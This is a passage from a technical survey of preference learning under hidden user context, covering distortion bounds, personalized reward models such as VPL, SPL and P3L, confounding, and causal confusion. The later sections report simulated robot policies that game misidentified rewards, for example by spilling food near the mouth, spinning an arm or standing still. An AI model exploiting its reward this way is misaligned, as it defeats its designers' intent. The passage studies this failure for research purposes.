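These examples show that standard training can choose the wrong answer, but not how bad the result can get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with distortion, an idea from voting theory. For each population, the paper divides the best average utility that any single policy could achieve by the average utility of the learned policy. Distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio over all populations. Because the comparison is with a single policy for everyone, distortion leaves out the loss from being unable to tell users apart. In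 the medication example, the ratio for never warning is $1.5/0.7 \approx 2.1$.

Their model puts utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x) - u(y)))$. The parameter $s$ sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}.$$

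If people choose a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D(s)$ is about 2.34. Even with unlimited data, a method might achieve only 43% of the best average utility.

The proof uses a small minority with a large stake. Suppose 4.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.5% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.02. With $s = 4.6$, any answer beats any other about half the time. The special answer therefore can't be identified from the data, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other answer. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong.

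Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is then at most $D(s)^2$, or about 5.5 in this example. For large $s$, it is at least about $s$, roughly twice the best possible guarantee.

Keeping the policy close to the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Suppose one very popular answer, $c$, appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it. Training can then only shift probability between two other answers, $a$ and $b$. A 96% majority values $a$ at 0.22, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while the remaining 4% value only $b$, at 1. Answer $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (4.9% of the time versus 4.6%), because the minority chooses $b$ so reliably. RLHF therefore favours $b$, although the average utility of $a$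 is five times higher. In the worst case, the distortion grows exponentially with $s$, and it has no upper limit if the two answers being compared are not sampled independently.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the same distance of the starting model, rather than fitting scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds $D(s)$, however developers sample the comparisons. In the example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, it would correctly choose $a$. In the medication example, it would still never warn, since the plain answer wins most comparisons.

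The worst results for RLHF depend on a large mismatch between the answers in the dataset and the starting model's answers. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is in that case.

All these guarantees concern a single policy for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider assistants that can observe which groups a user belongs to, for example from saved settings. Their algorithm learns one policy that achieves the $D(s)$ guarantee within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the policy is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. If group membership carries no information about preferences, $D(s)$ remains the best possible guarantee.

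Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the result on held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information.

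## Can a model infer the hidden context from a few choices?

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm has to observe which groups a user belongs to. An assistant without saved settings could instead estimate $z$ from a new user's choices between a few pairs of answers.

Suppose each pair contains a plain answer and one with a warning. Medicated users pick the warning 80% of the time, and the others pick the plain answer 80% of the time. If a user picks the warning once, the probability that they take medication rises from 30% to $0.24/0.38 \approx 63\%$. If they pick the plain answer, it falls to about 10%. The assistant should warn when this probability exceeds 1/6, because a missed warning lowers the reward by 5 and a needless one lowers it by 1. An assistant that acts on a single choice earns an average reward of $0.24 \times 5 + 0.56 \times 1 = 1.76$. With three choices it earns 1.97, compared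 with 1.5 for warning everyone and 2.2 for the oracle.

This calculation assumes we know the types of user and how each type chooses. In practice, a system has to learn both from data without type labels.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a model to infer the hidden context from a few choices. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), requires several comparisons from the same person but no other information about them.

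VPL uses two networks, an encoder and a reward model. The encoder takes a set $C$ of one person's labelled comparisons and outputs a normal distribution $q(z' \mid C)$ over a vector $z'$, the model's estimate of that person's context. The coordinates of $z'$ have no meaning fixed in advance. The reward model takes an option $a$ and a value of $z'$ drawn from this distribution, and returns a score $r(a, z')$. The probability that this person prefers $a$ to $b$ follows the Bradley–Terry formula, $\sigma(r(a,z') - r(b,z'))$.

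Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each recorded choice, averaged over every possible $z'$. That average is too expensive to compute, so VPL maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log \int p(a \succ b \mid z')\, p(z')\, dz' \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(a, z') - r(b, z')\big)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z' \mid C) \,\|\, p(z')\big).$$

Here $p(z')$ is the prior, a normal distribution that represents a person about whom nothing is known. The first term on the right is high when $z'$ helps to predict the person's choices. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the encoder should move only when the choices are informative. In practice, developers multiply the second term by a weight $\beta$.

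At each training step, the program picks a person, encodes some of their comparisons, draws a $z'$ and adjusts both networks to predict that person's choices better. It then trains a single policy that also takes $z'$ as input. In their control tasks, Poddar and colleagues drew a random $z'$ for each recorded trajectory and labelled its states with the rewards $r(s, z')$. Reinforcement learning on this data produced a policy whose behaviour depends on $z'$. The policy can adapt to a new user after they answer a few comparisons, without further training.

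### Putting users on the same scale

Comparisons don't show how strongly a user prefers one option to another, so they don't fix the scale of each user's learned rewards. If a user chooses consistently, widening the gap between two options' scores makes the recorded choices slightly more probable, so the size of the learned gap depends on when training stops. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z'$. This makes it hard to train one policy for everyone, because users with large rewards dominate the training.

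Their correction replaces each reward with the average probability that the user prefers this state to other states in the data:

$$\tilde r(s, z') = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\sigma\big(r(s, z') - r(s', z')\big)\big].$$

The result is a Borda count computed separately for each user, and it always lies between 0 and 1. In the maze task described below, it worked better than dividing by the largest reward, and dividing by the average reward failed badly.

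The correction also removes real differences in stakes. In the medication example, if users choose without error, each type gets a corrected reward of 0.75 for the answer it prefers and 0.25 for the other. Suppose a user in the noisy example picks the warning once and the plain answer once. The probability that this user takes medication is still 30%, so the assistant should warn them, but a policy that maximises the expected corrected reward would give the plain answer.

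### Choosing which questions to ask

Some comparisons are much more informative than others. If everyone agrees that tablets don't belong in a damp bathroom, asking about it reveals nothing about $z$. In the noisy example, one choice between a plain answer and a warning provides about 0.24 of the 0.88 bits needed to identify the user's type with certainty.

VPL selects questions by the mutual information between their answers and $z'$. It samples many candidate sets of questions from the data, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set (256 patterns for eight questions), and keeps the set with the highest mutual information. The search runs once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier answers. In Poddar and colleagues' control tasks, VPL performed as well with the selected questions as with at least twice as many randomly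 chosen ones.

### Results from 2024

In the maze task, a simulated robot has to reach a location marked with the user's favourite colour, but its input doesn't include the colour. Simulated users prefer whichever of two states is closer to their own goal. The standard reward model averaged the goals, and the resulting policy went to a place that suited none of the users. VPL's policy performed about as well as an oracle that was given the goal.

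Poddar and colleagues also tested three tasks about arranging objects:

- A robot arm had to put a box in one of two places. The standard policy picked a place without regard to the user.
- A household robot had to choose among five places for a bowl. Most of the simulated users ranked the desk first, and the standard model learned to choose the desk for everyone. VPL usually found the right place, and it kept a clear advantage when the number of users rose to 100.
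- A robot had to tidy kitchen objects either by material or by function. VPL became more accurate with more questions, because some objects go in the same place under both systems and asking about them is useless.

The language experiments use two new datasets. In Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated groups of users both like birds most and rabbits least but rank dogs and cats in opposite order, so only one of the six possible pairings is a conflict pair. The other dataset uses UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user chooses by one of these scores. The table gives the accuracy of reward models based on GPT-2, with distributional preference learning (DPL) as a second baseline.

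| Test | Standard model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The standard model scored 94.9% overall but failed on dogs versus cats, the only pairing that tests whether a model has inferred the user's preference. VPL's perfect score is less impressive because the choices it received from each user were always between dogs and cats, which directly revealed the preference it had to infer.

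In the two-user UltraFeedback data, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no preference. A model without the context can therefore only guess, and the 25-point gain must come from the user's earlier choices. A single run with Llama 2 (7B) gave a similar result, 76.4% for VPL and 47.2% for the standard model. With four users the gain was only 8 points. The model has more user types to tell apart, and two types often agree on a comparison, which then doesn't help to separate them.

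VPL also beat the baselines when Poddar and colleagues reversed 25% of a new user's answers, and longer sets of answers made it more robust to these errors. With 50% reversed, the answers contain no information, and VPL performed like the standard model. It also matched the standard model when all the data came from one type of user (77.2% and 77.0%).

### When the reward model ignores the encoder

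When VPL maximises its lower bound, training can easily reach a bad solution in which the encoder outputs the prior for everyone. The KL penalty is then zero, and the reward model can ignore $z'$ and predict whatever most people prefer, as it would under standard training. This problem, called posterior collapse, is familiar from other models with a variational encoder.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found it in VPL when they repeated the language experiments with Llama 3 models. To detect it, they measured the share of coordinates of $z'$ whose mean varies noticeably between users. With four simulated UltraFeedback users, this share was 0% for both model sizes and all three values of $\beta$ they tried. The $\beta$ values were small but positive, whereas Poddar and colleagues had set $\beta$ to 0 for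 UltraFeedback, which removes the reward for outputting the prior.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes of this collapse. First, text preferences are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so the encoder's early output is unreliable and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model receives the full prompt and answer, and can predict many choices from those alone. A more capable reward model may therefore be more prone to collapse. On Pets, VPL scored 99.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model but 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

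Their remedy starts from a simple check. Take a user's comparisons and swap the chosen and rejected answer in each, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same output. In a working encoder, Kim and Kim observed that the mean $\mu$ changed sign while the log-variance $\ell$ stayed the same. Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to behave this way by adding the loss

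$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ is a small weight. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same one.

SPL also passes $z'$ through a normalizing flow, a sequence of learned transformations that lets its distribution take a more complicated shape than a normal distribution. At each step, information that reverses under the swap controls how far $z'$ shifts, and information that stays the same controls how much it stretches. A further change lets $z'$ rescale and shift the reward model's internal representation of each answer, so that the influence of $z'$ can vary from user to user.

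| Reward model (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Pets | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

These figures can't be compared with those from 2024. A model without access to the context could not reach 62.6% on evenly split conflict pairs, so the two-user data must differ from the earlier version.

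SPL clearly helps with four users but adds only about 1 point with two. VPL had not collapsed in the two-user run, since about 91% of its coordinates varied between users, but it predicted choices no better than the standard model. Variation in $z'$ is evidently not enough to improve predictions, since it may reflect something about the comparisons other than the user's preferences.

Kim and Kim also removed SPL's components one at a time. On the four-user data, the flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either the swap loss or the adaptive use of $z'$ raised this to about 62%, and using all three was hardly better. Using all three mattered more when they reversed 25% of the preference labels. With those labels, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.4% with full SPL, almost the same as with clean labels. It scored 58.1% without the adaptive use of $z'$, and it collapsed when they removed the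 swap loss too.

SPL lost most of its advantage over the standard model when it was given fewer comparisons per user. It normally received up to eight. With only two to four, its accuracy on the four-user data was 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the standard model.

### Adapting to unfamiliar kinds of user

An encoder learns from the users in its training data, and a new user may want something that none of them wanted. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies this problem for a transformer that predicts a user's next choice from the earlier ones in its input. The paper proves that a simple version of this model can remain wrong about some users no matter how many of their choices it is given.

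In the proof, each option has known numerical features, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\theta$. For each earlier comparison $l$, let $x_l$ be the difference between the two options' features, and let $y_l$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice. A transformer with one layer of linear attention predicts the choice on a new comparison $x$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(m^\top U x\big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} y_l x_l.$$

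The average $m$ summarises the user's choices, and the matrix $U$ is fixed after training. If the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, $m$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[\tanh(x^\top\theta/2)\,x]$ as the number of choices grows. The function $\tanh$ flattens out for strong preferences, so no fixed matrix can convert $m$ back into $\theta$ for every user.

For example, suppose there is one feature, and the options always differ by 1 on it. A user with $\theta = 1$ has $m = 0.46$, so $U$ must be about 2.16 for the model to estimate this user's $\theta$ correctly. With the same $U$, a user with $\theta = 4$ has $m = 0.96$, and the model estimates $\theta$ as 2.1. It predicts that this user picks the preferred option 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. With several features, the error can also change which option the model predicts the user will prefer.

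The theorem covers only the one-layer model, although the paper describes the result as a limit on what binary choices can reveal. If a single user follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the comparisons are varied enough, unlimited choices determine $\theta$, and a model with a nonlinear final step could recover it. GPT-2, which the proof doesn't cover, showed a similar weakness in the experiments. The limited number of choices may not have contained enough information, or GPT-2 may have been trained on too narrow a range of users.

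The proposed solution uses response times. In the drift-diffusion model, if the difference in reward is $\Delta$, the average label is $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ and the average response time is $\tanh(\Delta/2)/(2\Delta)$. Dividing the first by the second cancels the troublesome function:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[y]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

In the medication example, the average times would be 0.10 for a stake of 5 and 0.23 for a stake of 1, in the model's time units. But the ratio requires averages, so the method assumes that several people with identical preferences answer each question, and it requires knowing which people those are.

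The simulations trained on two populations of users and tested on a third.

| Accuracy | Familiar users | Unfamiliar users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Results improved for unfamiliar users but got slightly worse for familiar ones. The paper also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. When GPT-2 was given 16 of a person's earlier choices, adding response times raised its accuracy for people in a held-out group from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four choices, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. The input also included each person's ratings of the foods, which already contained a lot of information about their tastes, so the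 model only had to infer how they combined the ratings.

### Learning from anonymous comparisons

VPL and SPL both need to know which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets don't record this, sometimes to protect the annotators' privacy. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a method for simulated control tasks that works without it. ("Steerable" means that the system adapts to a particular user when someone uses it.)

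The method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), first trains a network to represent each trajectory $\tau$ as a vector $\phi(\tau)$. The network takes trajectories with parts hidden as input and learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same trajectory and different vectors to different trajectories. For each comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction $w_i$ and its opposite, since one user may want more of what another wants less of.

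A new user then compares some trajectories. P3L gives each direction a weight according to how well it explains the choices,

$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(w_i^\top(\phi(\tau_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{rejected}}))\big)\Big),$$

and the weighted sum of the directions defines the user's reward function. The user can answer any number of comparisons. VPL's encoder for control tasks accepts only a fixed number, so Kalra and colleagues had to train a new one for each number they tried. (VPL's language version combines the comparisons with an attention layer and handled between two and eight.) On the other hand, P3L trains a separate policy for each new user, while VPL's single policy adapts immediately.

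Anonymous, conflicting labels are enough because reversing a label only reverses the difference vector. When opposing preferences roughly cancel out, this barely affects the directions that PCA finds. The directions therefore mostly describe how trajectories differ, and the new user's own choices indicate what that user wants.

Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that uses annotator identities to train the trajectory network. In one set of tasks, a robot in a simulated kitchen can do several things, such as open the microwave or move the kettle, and each user wants only one of them. The table shows the share of a user's choices that each reward model predicted and how often the resulting policy completed the task the user wanted.

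| Kitchen | Measure | Standard | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | Choices predicted | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Two tasks | Task completed | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Four tasks | Choices predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Four tasks | Task completed | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

Anonymous P3L predicted choices far better than VPL, but its policies completed slightly fewer tasks, so high accuracy on recorded trajectories did not ensure a reward that reinforcement learning could use. In a simpler task, where a robot arm reaches for one of four targets, Anonymous P3L's policies also did better. It predicted 93.5% of choices correctly and its policies earned an average reward of 28.6, compared with 52.0% and 20.4 for VPL. Two PCA directions were enough for the four targets, presumably because each direction and its opposite can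 cover two targets.

P3L also predicted the choices of users whose goal was absent from the training data. In the reaching task, its accuracy was 94.3% without annotator identities and 100% with them, compared with 42.3% for VPL. The reward advantage was smaller for the version without identities, which scored 22.7 compared with 19.6 for VPL.

VPL's results near 50% are much worse than those in the original VPL paper. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL collapsed in the larger, longer tasks, so they gave its encoder fewer comparisons to prevent this. In a simulated humanoid task, VPL received one comparison from each new user and P3L received 250, so the results are weak evidence about which method learns more from the same answers. P3L sometimes used many comparisons in other tasks too, with 60 in the main reaching experiment and 180 in the four-task kitchen.

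### Keeping several policies instead of inferring the context

A system can also avoid estimating $z$ during training by producing a varied set of policies, so that each group should have at least one that suits it. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), which needs neither annotator identities nor the number of groups.

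The method is designed for tasks with several steps, where it matters whether the same people lose out each time. Suppose each of two steps gives one group a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. If the same group benefits twice, the totals are 2 and 0, but if the groups take turns, both get 1. Distributional preference learning (DPL) can't distinguish these cases because it learns a separate distribution of utility for each step, but a set of complete reward functions, one for each group, can distinguish them.

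POPL treats every comparison as a separate test, which a policy passes if it makes the chosen behaviour more likely than the rejected one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy passes all the same tests and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if the labels contain no errors, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. Searching for Pareto-optimal policies should therefore find each group's best policy.

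The search begins with random candidates and uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Put all the comparisons in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that pass the first comparison. If none of them pass, keep them all.
3. Do the same with each later comparison until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out.
4. Repeat with new random orders to select a whole population, add small random changes to it, and start again.

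When two comparisons contradict each other, the one that comes first in the random order takes priority. Different orders therefore favour different groups, and some favour a minority.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Every comparison must be labelled correctly, because each one counts as a test and a policy that fits a single error can also be Pareto-optimal. The data must also include each group's preferences between the disputed options. If medicated users never compared A with B, a policy that always gives A could pass every recorded test, and the policy these users need would not be Pareto-optimal.

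Even with complete and accurate data, many Pareto-optimal policies may suit nobody. Suppose two groups disagree about ten medicines, and the data contain both groups' choices on each. A policy can follow either group on each medicine, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ Pareto-optimal policies, but only two match a real group. POPL relies on regularisation, which penalises some policies more than others, to make such mixtures less likely. This works only if policies that follow one group throughout are penalised less than those that switch between groups.

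Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that POPL did better than their baselines at producing policies and reward functions for distinct groups. They tested it on a synthetic problem, grid-world navigation, simulated robot manipulation, and jailbreak detection in language model data. Developers still need a few of a user's choices to match that user to a policy in the set. But they can use the whole set before they know anything about the user, for example by choosing the behaviour whose worst result across the learned reward functions is least bad.

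## What happens when the hidden context is correlated with something visible?

A model can also learn about a user from a cue in the input, such as a remark about tablets. The policy that relied on such remarks did badly once they no longer predicted anything, but it had no better information to use. Even a model with access to the variable that matters can learn to rely on a cue.

Suppose the assistant receives both the question and the user's medication list. In the training data, every medicated user mentions tablets and nobody else does. The rules "warn if the list contains a drug" and "warn if the question mentions tablets" give the same output on every training example, so they have the same loss. If the word is easier to detect than the drugs on the list, the model will probably learn the second rule. No amount of held-out data from the same source can distinguish the two rules.

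An imperfect cue causes nearly the same problem. If the rules disagree for 1 user in 100, the word-based rule still scores 99% on an ordinary test, getting only about ten of 1,000 comparisons wrong. On the earlier test set with the broken cue, where 31% of each group mentions tablets, the word-based rule is right for only $0.3 \times 0.31 + 0.7 \times 0.69 \approx 58\%$ of users, which is worse than the 70% from never warning anyone.

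### Confounding and overlap

Such cues often arise because the people who judge the answers also wrote the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal inference problem. In a drug trial, researchers see how a patient does on one treatment and must estimate how the same patient would have done on another. In preference learning, the treatment is a prompt $x$ with two answers $y$ and $y'$, and the outcome is the person's choice.

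Let $L(x; y, y')$ be 1 if a person would choose $y$ when shown this comparison, and 0 otherwise. Capital letters $X, Y, Y'$ stand for the comparison that the person actually judged. Developers would like to know $\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')]$, the share of all users who would choose $y$. Their data contain only the choices of people who happened to see that comparison. The two shares are equal,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'],$$

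if the recorded label is the person's real choice and two further assumptions hold. The first is unconfoundedness,

$$L(x; y, y') \perp\!\!\!\perp (X, Y, Y'),$$

which means that the comparison a person sees carries no information about how that person would judge any given comparison. The second is positivity, $0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') < 1$, which means that every comparison has some chance of appearing.

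Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical experts to illustrate a violation of unconfoundedness. Experts ask more questions about niche topics, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Suppose experts make up 10% of users but 90% of those who ask how the liver breaks down a drug. Suppose also that experts choose the technical answer 90% of the time and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. The technical answer then wins $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 83\%$ of comparisons in the data, although only 27% of all users would choose it.

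The 83% figure is correct for the people who currently ask this question. It becomes misleading when different people start asking it, or when the reward model learns to give jargon higher scores and does so even for answers to patients.

If developers know each user's context $z$, they can make the comparison within each context. Unconfoundedness then only has to hold among users with the same $z$, and positivity becomes overlap:

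$$L(x; y, y') \perp\!\!\!\perp (X, Y, Y') \mid z, \qquad 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y' \mid z) < 1.$$

Overlap requires that each kind of user has some chance of judging every kind of comparison. If experts never judge answers to simple questions, the data contain no evidence about which of those answers they would prefer.

Taken literally, overlap is hopeless for text, because hardly any two users judge the same pair of answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that rewards depend on a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, and require overlap only for combinations of features. Even this can fail. Complete answers are rarely short, for example, so it is hard to tell whether people who choose long answers want length or completeness. (These assumptions are sufficient for learning the right preferences, but not always necessary.)

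Randomly assigning prompts to annotators removes the confounding but not the disagreement between users, so a pooled reward model would still rank answers by Borda count.

### Two experiments with reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested what happens when two qualities of an answer vary together. They used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the correlation between the two score differences ranged from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received only the text, as embeddings from Llama 3 (8B), and had to learn what determined the labels.

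| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the correlation is broken | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The second test set contains only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Such pairs are probably harder for any model because the two qualities partly cancel out, which would explain the gap between the rows at zero correlation. As the correlation in the training data increases, accuracy in the second row falls from 64.5% to 57.8%, while accuracy on familiar data falls by less than 2 points.

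The reason is that pairs with conflicting qualities are the ones that show how much each quality matters. If the score differences are normally distributed with correlation $c$, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi},$$

which is 50% at $c = 0$ and only 14% at $c = 0.9$. More data would eventually make up for this, unless the correlation were perfect. The problem is not confined to artificial training sets, because in UltraFeedback as a whole the correlation is 0.63.

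The second experiment concerns confounding by the user's objective. It uses the version of HH-RLHF that Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled, in which both types of prompt have labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The parameter $\rho$ is the probability that the prompt type matches the user's objective. At $\rho = 1$, users who care about harmlessness judge only prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, as in the original data. At $\rho = 0.5$, prompt type and objective are unrelated.

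All three reward models in the experiment receive the user's objective as an input, so this context is not hidden from them. They differ in how they use it:

- The base model puts the objective and the text embedding into a single network.
- The multihead model first computes a representation of the text without using the objective. It then passes this representation to one of two smaller networks, one for each objective.
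- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to predict the objective from the representation. Training rewards the representation for making this prediction fail, so that it discards information about the prompt type and keeps what is useful for predicting choices.

| $\rho$ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
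| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

As $\rho$ rises, accuracy improves on matched cases and worsens on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would think the models were improving. Comparisons between matched and mismatched cases at the same $\rho$ are less reliable, because GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched labels and humans supplied the matched ones.

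The multihead design beats the base model by 2.9 points on mismatched cases even without confounding, but by only 0.4 points at $\rho = 0.9$. Adversarial training adds a further 0.8 points without confounding and 2.6 points at $\rho = 0.9$, so it does seem to counteract confounding. At $\rho = 1$ neither helps, and all three models score just below 55%. The training data then contain no judgements of harmful prompts by users focused on helpfulness, and discarding information about the prompt type can't replace the missing judgements.

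A model that has to infer the objective from earlier choices faces a harder version of this problem, because the earlier prompts may reveal the objective. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of shortcut when reversing the labels in a user's history barely affected their reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that developers should control the data instead of relying on better architectures, for example by generating pairs of answers that differ in only one quality.

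### Causal confusion in reward learning

Low accuracy on a modified test set shows that a reward model has learned the wrong thing, but not how a policy would behave when optimised against it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied that behaviour in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

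Each task has a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it, added varying amounts of random action to produce better and worse trajectories, and labelled pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. They then fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained a new policy on that model. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the policy trained on the reward model and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

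| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward is higher for the worse policy in every task, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In Feeding, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. There, the signed and absolute distances between spoon and mouth both shrink as the spoon gets closer. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, but that distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

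Tien and colleagues then varied three conditions, starting with the number of distractor features, which are inputs with no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, while the joint angles and speeds are distractors. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance in Reacher but didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which affects the true reward.

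The second condition added noise to the labels. The researchers simulated people who chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of bad trajectories, or made mistakes 10% of the time. Policies got much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. For two of the four kinds of noise, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

The EPIC distance did not reveal the problem when the researchers computed it over the reward model's training data. On that data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels. Over the states that the trained policies reached, rewards learned from clean labels were closer. This fits how EPIC depends on its coverage distribution. The learned reward was accurate in states like those in its training data, but the policy reached states unlike them.

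The third condition, partial observability, is closest to the medication example. In Feeding, the reward model's input left out the food, although the labels still depended on whether the food reached the mouth. The policy learned to bring the spoon near the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model's input included the food, the success rate in this comparison was 97%. A policy trained on the true reward, without the food in its own input, succeeded 99% of the time. The policy therefore had enough information for the task, and the failure came from the reward model's missing input.

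Tien and colleagues tried using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the training distribution, but performance became even worse because the agent also exploited the network that estimated the divergence.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with cues planted in the data. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that goes straight to the goal stops there, so calm water usually accompanies success. If the reward model learns to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal, a policy can get high reward by standing still anywhere. The other three tasks put the goal in a typical place, or give it a typical colour, in 90% of training cases.

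One remedy is to select the most informative trajectories and collect enough comparisons to rank them all. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average true return over five runs from 8.7 to 17.7. The standard method's results varied widely between runs because some reward models learned the goal and others learned the cue. No method did well in a task about finding the right door, and the statistical evidence for improvement in the other tasks was modest.

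### A correct reward and the wrong goal

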